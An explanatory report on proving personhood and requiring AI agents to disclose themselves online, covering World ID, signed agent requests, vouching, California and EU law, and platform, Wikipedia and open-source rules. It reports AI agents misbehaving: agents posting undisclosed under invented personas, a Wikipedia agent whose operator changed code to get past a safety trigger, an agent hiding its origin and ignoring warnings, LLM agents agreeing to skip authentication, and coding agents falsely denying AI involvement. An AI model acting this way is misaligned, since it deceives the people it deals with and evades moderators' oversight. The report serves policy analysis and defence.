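The largest system of this kind is World ID. Applicants look into an Orb, a spherical device that scans their irises. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded World ID's developer, Tools for Humanity. Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI when they published their paper, which states that it doesn't endorse World ID.

World's count of IDs includes people who haven't verified themselves. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reports 26.1 million World IDs in April 2025, but only 12.35 million verified holders. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* puts the verified total at 10 million in January 2025. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) puts it at about 17.9 million by April 2026, with roughly 1.1 million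 in North America. An American forum that required World ID would therefore shut out nearly all its users.

Some of those people signed up partly for cryptocurrency. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that World is now moving from growth driven by token rewards to paid verification. Tinder, which had tried World ID in Japan, is extending it to the United States so users can show that a real person is behind their profile. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) also lists Zoom, Docusign and Okta as partners, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks. The list of partners doesn't show how many of their customers use the check.

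World also offers weaker proofs that need no Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes a quick phone check called Proof of Presence and a way to confirm details such as age from government documents. World claims that someone is a unique person only if they have visited an Orb, so a site that accepts the phone check shouldn't assume that each person has only one account.

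Governments could issue personhood credentials based on documents they already provide. Adler and colleagues mention the European Union's digital identity wallets and British Columbia's Person Credential as related projects. Some digital IDs would not qualify. Estonia's ID card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online, but its purpose is to identify the signer.

Reddit asks an account to prove that there is a person behind it only when it already suspects there isn't, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). This spares most users the trouble, but agents that Reddit failed to detect would never face the check. Humans who were wrongly flagged could clear themselves, so they would be much better off than under automatic bans. Some agents could also pass if their operators took the test for them.

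McKay (2026) reports in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* that Reddit also plans to become a "primarily logged-in experience". A login requirement doesn't test whether a user is human, because an agent with an account can log in.

### Signed requests from agents

Although an agent can't prove that it is human, it can prove where it comes from. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft internet standard for this, usually called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google.

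The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request it sends to a website and includes that address, so the website can fetch the keys and check the signature. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* works through an example in which OpenAI's agent gives its address as chatgpt.com. A program that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT would fail the check because it wouldn't have OpenAI's private key.

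Elimelech reports in *web-bot-auth* that OpenAI already signs its agent's requests, Google is experimenting with signing, and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel can verify signatures. The working group's specifications were due by the end of April 2026, but the September version was still a draft.

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show who operates an agent or whether the agent is benign. The standard is meant for honest programs that want websites to recognise them, so it doesn't stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. An operator who wants an agent to pass as a person can leave its requests unsigned.

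Signing could still identify agents whose operators never meant to hide them. If a commercial product signed its requests by default, a forum's administrators would know that a machine was posting, but readers would know only if the forum used the signature to label the posts.

The forum would also need to check whether the agent's signature covered the text of its post. That text would be in the body of the request, which the draft lets agents sign but doesn't require them to. If an agent signed only what the draft requires, someone who intercepted the request could reuse its signature to send the same site a different message until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

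### Records of who owns an agent

A signature identifies a key, but someone with a complaint about an agent usually wants to find its owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a record that binds an agent to the human responsible for it, with separate permissions that expire. In its example, Alice owns an agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She remains its accountable owner after the permission expires.

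*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes similar credentials that bind an agent to a person or an organisation. It also finds that standards bodies mostly treat agents as "workloads" (programs that run inside an organisation's systems) rather than as users. That approach works better for a company tracking its own software than for a forum dealing with strangers.

Public registries let anyone look up an agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) covers several blockchain standards for these registries, including ERC-8004, which helps people and programs discover agents. It points out that an agent has no body to make it unique, so a registry has to define uniqueness by the agent's model, operator and declared abilities. One operator could presumably register many near-identical agents unless the registry also checked the operator. The paper also cites a trial in which LLM agents sometimes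 agreed to skip authentication, which is a good reason to have ordinary software enforce it.

Commerce has several working schemes for verifying agents or the people they act for. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that attaches a user's signed authorisation to an agent's purchase, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. A shop can refuse to sell to an agent that won't identify itself, but a forum is less able to enforce identification because the agent can sign up as a person instead.

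An agent could also use its owner's proof of personhood. Under a proposal from Adler and colleagues, a site would learn that a real person is behind an agent, but not who, and could suspend that person's right to send agents if one misbehaved. World's commercial argument for this is that limits per person will matter more because the number of agents can keep growing while the number of people is finite. Its partners' products are at an early stage. CMOtech reports that Vercel's tool can require human approval for a step in an automated process and records when a person was involved, while Okta's planned "Human Principal", meant to verify whether a human is behind an agent, has no promised delivery date.

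Code-hosting sites have a simpler identifier, the machine account. Devin and Copilot, for example, use bot accounts. Other coding agents work through their users' accounts, so an ordinary account is no evidence that a person wrote the code.

### Vouching for contributors

A software project can also ask people it trusts to vouch for an account. Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this in February 2026. He wrote that AI had "eliminated the natural barrier to entry" that once let open-source projects trust strangers by default.

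The tool, Vouch, keeps a plain text file of approved and blocked contributors (It's FOSS, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*). A trusted member adds a newcomer by commenting on GitHub, and the software closes pull requests from people who haven't been vouched for. Members can also block someone by "denouncing" them. Hashimoto, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026), leaves each project to decide who deserves a vouch and how they get it. A later version lets projects keep a separate list of the people allowed to vouch. Ecosyste.ms recorded 3,024 stars for Vouch eleven days after its repository appeared, which shows interest but not how many projects use it.

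Vouch would probably have stopped MJ Rathbun's pull request to matplotlib before a maintainer had to read it. But a maintainer might well have vouched for a newcomer as productive as Kai Gritun. Newcomers are also likely to introduce themselves in a written comment, which an agent can easily produce.

A mistaken vouch does more harm when projects share their lists. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by rosslazer, describes a program that collects the files from across GitHub and scores each contributor, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The planned next step is to approve contributors automatically based on these scores. An agent vouched for by a few popular projects could then gain approval at many others where nobody had looked at its work.

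### What each proof establishes

| Approach | Machine-written text? | Machine-run account? | Several accounts, one operator? | Answerable person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | No answer | No answer | Limits accounts per person on a site | No name, but the site can ban the person |
| Signed request | No answer | Yes, if the agent signs | No answer | Identifies at most the provider |
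| Ownership record | No answer | Yes, for a registered agent | Yes, if the agents list the same owner | Yes, if the record is accurate |
| Machine account | Often suggests it | Yes, at least in part | No answer | Depends on the account |
| Vouching | No answer | Only the sponsor's opinion | Only the sponsor's opinion | A sponsor, and perhaps the contributor |

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but an AI agent may still be writing under the account. The credential is therefore most useful against operators with many accounts. If the platform had allowed each person only one account, the Zurich researchers would have needed credentials from 33 people for the accounts in their r/changemyview archive, while the operators of Rathbun and Gritun could have used their own credentials.

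### Credentials that change hands

People can sell or lend a credential, or open an account with it and hand the account over. Adler and colleagues call the organised version an "authentication farm" and compare it to services that pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. They treat such farms as a risk to plan for and document no cases. But there is clearly demand for fake accounts. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering them was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

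Their main reply is that a limit per site makes such farms much less productive. Someone who sells a forum account uses up their own place on that forum, so each account needs another willing seller. If credentials expired quickly or holders had to prove themselves again, the buyer would have to keep going back to the seller. These measures make a large network more expensive, but the cost of a single account might not deter anyone.

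A verified person can also give an account to an agent without payment. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could have an agent run a dating scam from a verified profile, but argue that one profile does less damage than hundreds. To enforce a ban on giving accounts to agents, they suggest looking for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours. A site that wants only humans to post would therefore still need a detector, which would sometimes be wrong.

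A thief may take over an account that has already passed every check. The Fedora contributor said this had happened to him, and neither a credential checked at sign-up nor a vouch from years earlier would have revealed it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest periodic reverification to limit hijacking. Reverification should work when the thief has only a password, but not when the thief also controls the phone that holds the credential.

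To deal with loss and theft, World added account recovery and let users replace their keys in an April 2026 upgrade, according to Salmon (2026) in *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business*. Recovery is difficult to combine with privacy. An issuer that keeps no record of which credential belongs to whom can't easily tell the owner from a thief. If it replaces credentials too readily, one person could collect several.

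### People without documents or a nearby Orb

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*, a United Nations summary of a World Bank survey, reports that women, rural communities and less educated people are most affected. A wiki that accepted only government credentials would lose contributors from the groups that are hardest to recruit.

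As proponents point out, biometric issuers could in principle enrol people whom governments have missed, because nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint. But an iris scan requires a trip to a scanner, and a credential generally requires a device to store it. Adler and colleagues recommend having several kinds of issuer and suggest making credentials optional for basic services. Optional credentials exclude fewer people, though the paper concedes that readers may start to discount anyone without one.

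Vouching needs no documents, but it excludes people in a different way, by favouring newcomers who already know somebody on the project. Beginners, for whom matplotlib had reserved the task that Rathbun took, are the least likely to have a sponsor.

### What issuers could do

INSS's *The Orb's Eye*, an analysis from the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track and profile people across borders. It adds that a person can change a stolen password but not a stolen iris pattern. Several governments have investigated World or restricted its data collection, though some have since lifted the restrictions.

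Proponents reply that the cryptography keeps the issuer from tracking people. In a system that meets Adler and colleagues' requirements, the issuer learns nothing when someone uses a credential, and can't connect a person's accounts even if it conspires with the sites. World's April upgrade introduced single-use nullifiers to strengthen anonymity. This is a strong answer to the fear that an issuer will read people's posts, provided that the issuer builds the system as described. Most users can't check whether it has, and Adler and colleagues list this as an open question. The cryptography also doesn't protect what the issuer sees at enrolment, or stop sites from recognising visitors by their browsers.

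An issuer can also abuse its power to decide who gets a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, who may then be unable to convince anyone that they are real. It could also approve keys for people who don't exist, for use in influence operations. Those credentials would pass a forum's checks because the proofs would be mathematically valid. The forum could refuse every credential from that government, but this would exclude real citizens who have no other issuer.

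## Laws that require bots to identify themselves

A law can make disclosure compulsory, whereas credentials and signed requests help only if someone uses them. The laws now in force put this duty on different parties. California's applies to the person who uses a bot, and only if the bot is meant to win a sale or a vote. The European Union's applies mainly to the companies that develop AI systems, regardless of what their agents do. An agent that submits code under an invented name and isn't selling anything is outside California's law, and whether EU law covers it depends on who built it.

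### California's SB 1001

California passed SB 1001 in 2018, and it has applied since July 2019. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) describes it as the first US law of its kind.

Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 17940* (2018), an online account is a bot if automation, and not a person, produces all or "substantially all" of what it does or posts. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it covers scripted spam accounts as well as LLM agents. An account that a person and a program share might not count, and the statute gives no percentage for "substantially all".

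Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only by doing all of the following:

- using a bot to communicate online with someone in California
- intending to mislead them about its artificial identity
- doing so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication
- aiming to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

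A clear and conspicuous notice that the account is a bot removes the liability.

The condition about content is easy to overlook. A bot that posed as a satisfied customer would probably meet it, but one that posed as a shop assistant and quoted accurate prices might not. Even so, Sampson and Van Eecke report in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the part about sales has generally been read to include any customer-service bot. Following that reading is sensible for a company that wants to avoid trouble, but the law's wording would give the company a reasonable defence if it did not.

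The condition about elections also leaves out a lot of political activity. The law would probably not cover the X accounts that posed as Americans and complained about data centres unless a prosecutor could connect them to a particular vote.

SB 1001 applies to small forums as well as large platforms. It defines an "online platform" as a site with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but the prohibition uses the broader word "online". Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) notes that platforms have no duty to look for bots or label them, because the law exempts their service providers.

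Lawyers have disagreed about enforcement from the start, because SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. According to Perkins Coie, public officials can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, but people deceived by a bot can't sue under SB 1001. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, noted that the statute doesn't specify who can enforce it or whether private individuals can sue, and expected that a court would have to decide.

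It is unclear whether anyone has enforced the law. *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to widen the law, argues for the change without citing any enforcement action. This suggests that the law has rarely been enforced, but the committee may have left out cases it had no reason to mention.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed the conditions about sales and votes and covered any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Anyone who used such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it identified itself at first contact, answered truthfully when asked what it was, and didn't mislead people about being a bot. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

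The bill's author also agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight. That would have led to arguments about whether an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who gave the agent only brief replies, was overseeing it.

The California Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, despite free-speech objections from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Senate held the bill in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025), and the two-year session has since ended.

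### Newer US state laws

More recent state laws mostly cover particular commercial uses of AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*, California's SB 243 requires companies to tell users that AI companions aren't real. Utah and Maine require disclosure in some dealings between businesses and consumers.

In August 2026 California's legislature passed AB 1609, a bill that sets disclosure requirements for customer-service chatbots at large businesses, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill would become law unless Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it by 30 September, according to the timetable in Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

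California is also introducing duties for platforms, but these concern content. Ungovr lists AB 853, which amends the state's AI Transparency Act and takes effect in January 2027. AB 2713, a bill from the 2026 session, deals with how large platforms detect and display provenance data, which is information attached to a file about how the file was made. Such data might show that a profile picture came from an image generator, but not whether a machine ran the account.

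### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells its own agent is therefore the provider, and a business that runs it is the deployer. An operator who builds and runs an agent can be both.

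Four of the duties in the European Commission's *Article 50* matter for online accounts:

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | It is already obvious |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing; no substantial change to the user's input |
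| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Lighter disclosure for evident art, satire or fiction |
| Disclose AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Human review or editorial control, plus somebody with editorial responsibility |

Each duty also exempts certain uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime. The information must be clear, and people must receive it by the time they first interact with the system or are exposed to the content.

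Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the most significant change for most businesses was the postponement of most rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone ones. The only Article 50 duty the amendment delayed was marking. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a grace period that has just ended.

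Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two limits. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement and can act on a complaint from anyone. The EU's AI Office handles some systems, including those whose provider also makes the underlying model.

### What the Commission expects of agents

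The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) name AI bots on social networks and coding agents as examples of systems that must disclose themselves under Article 50, though the article itself doesn't mention agents. The Commission published the guidelines in English on 20 July, and they are now available in the other EU languages through its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

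The developer of a general-purpose agent often can't predict whom it will interact with. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should therefore build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The agent should also name the person it acts for, so that others know who is accountable. Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI, so a provider could reasonably argue in court that the Commission has added a duty that isn't in the law.

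According to the European Commission, disclosure isn't enough if it appears only in terms and conditions, a web address, documentation or a hidden mark that only software can read. MJ Rathbun's disclosure on its website probably wouldn't have been enough if Article 50 had applied in February. An agent must also disclose what it is when somebody asks.

Providers can't easily rely on the exception for obvious cases. The guidelines limit it to situations where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A code assistant available only to professional developers qualifies because its users don't expect a human, but a maintainer generally expects a pull request from a stranger to come from a person.

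The duty covers only direct interaction. If an AI tool drafts a message and a person properly reviews and sends it, the recipient is dealing with that person. Having somebody who could step in isn't enough. The duty therefore doesn't apply to a developer who checks AI-written code before submitting it, but it does apply to an unattended agent, even if its operator occasionally looks at the logs.

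The Commission has also approved a code of practice, published in June 2026, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Its main requirements are several layers of machine-readable marks from providers and labels from deployers (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The code covers generated content but not interactive systems' duty to disclose that they are AI, so it doesn't give developers of agents an agreed way to meet that duty.

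### Marks on text and labels on posts

The marking duty might eventually make machine-written posts easier to detect. Providers must both add the marks and make a means of detection available, so a moderator could in principle check a suspicious comment. The duty doesn't cover grammar correction or translation, which should spare many people who only polish their own writing with AI. It also doesn't cover source code, including comments that are an integral part of the code, or very short outputs such as single words.

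Deployers have to label text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. Under the guidelines, this includes opinions as well as facts, and any political, scientific or cultural development that may merit public debate. The duty could easily cover posts by an agent that argues about tariffs on an open forum. The French advertising agency's fake local news sites are an even clearer example, since a business that published such articles now would have to disclose that AI had written them. It could omit the label only if a knowledgeable person had reviewed the substance, including the facts, rather than just the grammar, and somebody took legal responsibility for publication.

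Article 50 of the EU AI Act may require a label on a realistic AI-generated profile photo even if it resembles nobody in particular. The article requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made content that resembles "existing" people, objects or events and falsely appears authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, but a court might find that interpretation too broad.

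Both labelling duties have a large gap, because people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers. The guidelines say this exempts individuals who make deepfakes and post them on social media in a personal capacity. A hobbyist running a hundred political personas could therefore claim an exemption that would not be open to a company running the same accounts.

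Scientists may also be exempt. The Act excludes AI systems developed and used solely for research, and the guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in spoken conversation. A team repeating the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview could try to rely on this exclusion but would still have to follow research ethics rules.

### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

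A platform that only distributes content is neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI that made it, so Article 50 doesn't make the platform responsible for an agent merely because the agent posts there. The European Commission does encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections and public debate. Article 34 requires the assessment to consider how inauthentic use and automated exploitation of the service affect those risks. A platform that ignored large networks of undisclosed agents could therefore break the law and be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

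These duties concern risk across the whole service and don't entitle a user to know whether a particular account is a machine. One measure listed in Article 35 is prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not AI made them, but that item doesn't mention text. Platforms can choose other measures, such as removing coordinated networks. Most forums and project sites are too small for these rules to apply.

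### China's labelling measures

China puts more of the work on platforms. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put hidden labels in the metadata of the files they generate, along with visible labels on content that might confuse the public. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms then check what users post and add one of three notices:

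| What the platform finds | Notice it adds |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but a declaration from the user | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The last notice depends on a detector, so it will sometimes appear on human work. Other Chinese laws set the penalties. Like the EU's marking duty, the measures apply to content rather than to accounts.

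### A coding agent with an invented name

Suppose that in December 2026 someone in Germany opens a GitHub account for "Lena Hartmann", a fictional developer, and an AI agent runs it. The agent finds a bug in an open-source project, submits a fix and answers questions from maintainers in California and France. It isn't selling anything or trying to influence an election, and it never mentions that it is a machine.

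The account is a bot under California's SB 1001, and its operator intends to mislead people about that. But the operator hasn't broken the law, because the code does what its description says and the operator isn't trying to bring about a sale or influence an election. AB 410 would have required the account to disclose that it is a bot.

Under EU law, the agent's conversation with the maintainers counts as direct interaction, so the duty to disclose falls on the agent's provider. If the operator uses a finished commercial product, the provider is clearly the company that sells it. That company must design the product to tell the maintainers that it is an AI and, on the Commission's reading, for whom it is acting. Under the guidelines, the provider is responsible for this throughout the product's life, whoever uses it. Letting users switch off the only visible disclosure would be hard to reconcile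 with the guidelines, at least when the agent submits code unattended.

The provider is much harder to identify if the operator builds the agent from OpenClaw and a separate model. Releasing an AI system as open source doesn't exempt it from Article 50, but the guidelines do exempt free and open-source components that aren't AI systems in themselves. OpenClaw's developers could argue that their framework is only a component because it can't do anything without a model. However, it supplies most of what turns a model into an agent. Article 50 applies to systems, so the model's developer has no duty for the model alone.

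The operator could then be the provider, because they assembled an AI system and put it into service. The personal-use exemption wouldn't help, because it covers only deployers. But the European Commission's example of someone building a system for their own use is an organisation with an in-house chatbot, not a hobbyist with a persona file. The definition also requires the provider to act under its "own name or trademark", which doesn't clearly describe someone using the false name Lena Hartmann. Lawyers could reasonably argue either side, and the guidelines don't settle the question.

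An operator outside the EU may still have this duty. The Act can apply to foreign providers when people in the EU use their system's output, but not if that use is only incidental or unforeseeable. An operator who sends an agent to a project with French maintainers would struggle to argue that the maintainers' involvement was unforeseeable.

The other duties add little in this case. The fix needs no mark because it is source code. The provider must mark the pull request's description and the agent's replies because they are ordinary text, but the maintainers would have to run a detection tool to find the mark. If the operator were a company and gave Lena a realistic AI-generated portrait, the company might have to label the portrait as a deepfake but could leave the rest of the persona undisclosed.

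| Party | Duty to disclose under SB 1001 | Duty to disclose the agent under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator using a finished commercial agent | None, without a sale or vote | None as a deployer |
| Operator who assembled the agent | None, without a sale or vote | Possibly, as a provider |
| Company that sells a finished agent | None, unless it uses the bot itself | Yes |
| Developers of an open-source framework | None, unless they use the bot themselves | Only if the framework is an AI system in itself |
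| Developer of the model alone | None | None |
| Code-hosting site | None | None, if it only hosts the account |

If the framework is only a component and the person who assembled the agent isn't a provider, neither law requires anyone to tell the maintainers that Lena Hartmann is an AI agent.

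## Rules set by platforms, wikis and software projects

A site can require an account like Lena Hartmann's to disclose that it is run by a machine even where no law does, and it can close the account without going to court. X, Reddit and Wikipedia all allow some automated accounts, so their rules have to distinguish wanted bots from unwanted ones.

### Social platforms

In March 2020, Twitter, now X, began requiring developers to label every bot, including useful ones, according to The Star's *Not all Twitter bots are bad* (2020). Today X's *Developer Policy* requires anyone who runs a bot through X's API, the interface that lets programs post directly, to "clearly indicate what the account is and who is responsible for it", for example in the profile.

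X also has an "automated" label. The person who manages the bot switches it on, which links the bot to that person's account. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the automation rules require this label. But the same page describes the label as an invitation-only test, and the automation rules, which X updated in April 2026, don't mention the label.

X's *Automation rules* allow automated posts that inform or entertain. Automated replies are allowed only if the recipient invited them, and operators need X's written approval before a bot may write replies with AI. Operators may not automate several accounts for nearly the same purpose, which rules out most automated sock puppets. They also may not script X's website instead of using the API, so an OpenClaw agent that posted through a browser would break the rules even if it was labelled as a bot in its profile. X's *Developer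 Guidelines* list the penalties as suspension of the app, loss of API access and a permanent account ban.

In February 2026 X built part of the reply rule into its API. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a program can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the account. X needs no detector to enforce this because the API rejects all other replies. But replies typed on the website still go through, so an agent that controls a browser can avoid the restriction until X notices the scripting.

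Reddit announced its own changes in March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now have an "[App]" label, which developers register to receive and which has appeared on profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Foundation, a marketing agency, says bots built with Reddit's official tools are labelled "Developer Platform App" and other permitted bots are labelled "App". Reddit can presumably recognise bots built with its own tools, but it depends on developers to declare the others. An undeclared account that behaves suspiciously, for example by posting very fast, may have to pass Reddit's human check, according to Biometric Update.

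Instagram's new label applies to profiles whose supposed owner is an AI-generated person, and creators who only use AI tools don't need it, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. A person who runs an invented model's profile by hand would need the label, but an agent that runs a real person's profile apparently would not. WorkOS, a software company, therefore isn't quite right to interpret the label as showing whether there is a human behind the account. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* describes an earlier test of a voluntary label for accounts that often share AI-made images and video.

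| Platform | What needs a label | Who declares it | What violators risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Bots that use the API | The bot's manager | Suspension, loss of API access or a ban |
| Reddit | Permitted automated accounts | The developer, by registering | Removal |
| Instagram | Profiles of AI-generated people | The creator | Action by Meta, with a right to appeal |

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

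Programs have edited Wikipedia since 2002, and its volunteers have built a much more thorough system than the platforms' labels. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, sets out the process for the English edition:

1. An experienced editor in good standing opens a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot". Its user page identifies the operator's own account.
2. The operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want the task done.
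3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. Other editors comment, and the group approves or declines the task.
5. For an approved bot, an editor with the power to change account rights adds a "bot" flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.
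6. The operator remains responsible for everything the bot does, and a completely new task usually needs a new request.

Any administrator may immediately block an account that performs automated tasks without approval. Editors don't have to show that its edits were bad.

The operator can be pseudonymous, since the policy requires a Wikipedia account and not a legal name. Other editors still know whom to contact when the bot makes a mistake. The bot also becomes less visible only after people have examined its work, whereas an undisclosed agent avoids that examination.

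It would be hard to get approval for an LLM agent that writes articles, because the policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that need human judgement, such as correcting spelling. Operators also shouldn't use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot.

### Agents on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. When they raised this, the account admitted it was an OpenClaw agent running on Claude. ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia administrator, blocked the account under the rule against unregistered bots.

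The existing policy was enough to remove the agent once it had confessed, but identifying its operator was harder. The agent published what it said was the operator's full name. Editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. An approved bot's user page would have listed its operator's account from the start.

Editors also tried to stop the agent with a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude. The agent stopped responding the first time, but the same string had no effect about a week later. An editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between.

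Another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, appeared later that month. It disclosed nothing, ignored warnings and hid its origin by connecting through home internet addresses. Editors blocked it too, apparently because they recognized its edits across many articles as AI-written.

Some editors argued that Wikipedia's rule on bot-like editing already covers such agents. That rule lets editors treat very fast editing as a bot's work even when a person does it, so they don't have to prove whether a person or a program is behind the account. But the rule relies on speed, and TomWikiAssist edited at about the pace of a human.

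The same month, Wikipedia banned using AI "to generate or rewrite" articles, having previously banned it only for writing new ones from scratch, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026). Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the result. An undisclosed agent that writes articles breaks both the content rule and the bot policy, while a person who pastes in a generated article breaks only the content rule.

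In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation into agents that it attributed to OpenAI, as Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). Nobody had disclosed the agents or sought approval for them. Some had made edits that were never published, and some had made "potentially malicious edits" to fetch data from other sites through a citation tool. The foundation had begun looking only after other reports of stray agents, and it was concerned about how much effort the search took. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

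### Software projects

GitHub lets each project decide how open to be. Maintainers can turn off pull requests altogether or allow only collaborators to open issues, as GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* explains. Projects have made very different choices:

| Project | Rule | What maintainers need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | Bug reports are welcome, but no code from outsiders | Whether the contributor is an outsider |
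| matplotlib | A human must understand new code, and some tasks are for beginners | Whether a person is involved, and how experienced they are |
| Starship | No unsupervised autonomous agents | Whether a person supervised the work |
| Linux kernel | AI help is allowed, but a human must review, sign and take responsibility | Whether the signer is a real, responsible person |
| Fedora, 2025 draft | AI help is allowed, and the contributor is fully accountable | Who the contributor is |
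| AutoGPT | Agents are welcome if their work meets the project's requirements | Whether the work meets them |

Rules near the top and bottom of the table are easier to enforce because they don't require telling agents from people. SQLite's rule also excludes every human outsider, so it wouldn't work for most projects that depend on volunteers.

Fedora's draft treated the contributor as the author of whatever an AI tool produced. Its first version also encouraged using AI assistants, but a second was more neutral. Discussing the draft in *How to check copyright?*, io-cat (2025) agreed that the person should be responsible, but objected that models can't reliably supply the licensing information contributors need to follow Fedora's rules.

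Rules that make "the contributor" accountable work well when a known person submits bad AI-written code, but much less well when nobody knows who is using the account. In the 2026 incident on Fedora's bug tracker, the account's owner said that somebody else had been using it, and the accountability rule didn't settle who the contributor was.

A disclosure line in a commit is easier to provide but also easier to fake. Some coding agents sign with the wrong model's name or deny that AI was involved, so a project that asks for disclosure should expect some incorrect answers even from honest operators.

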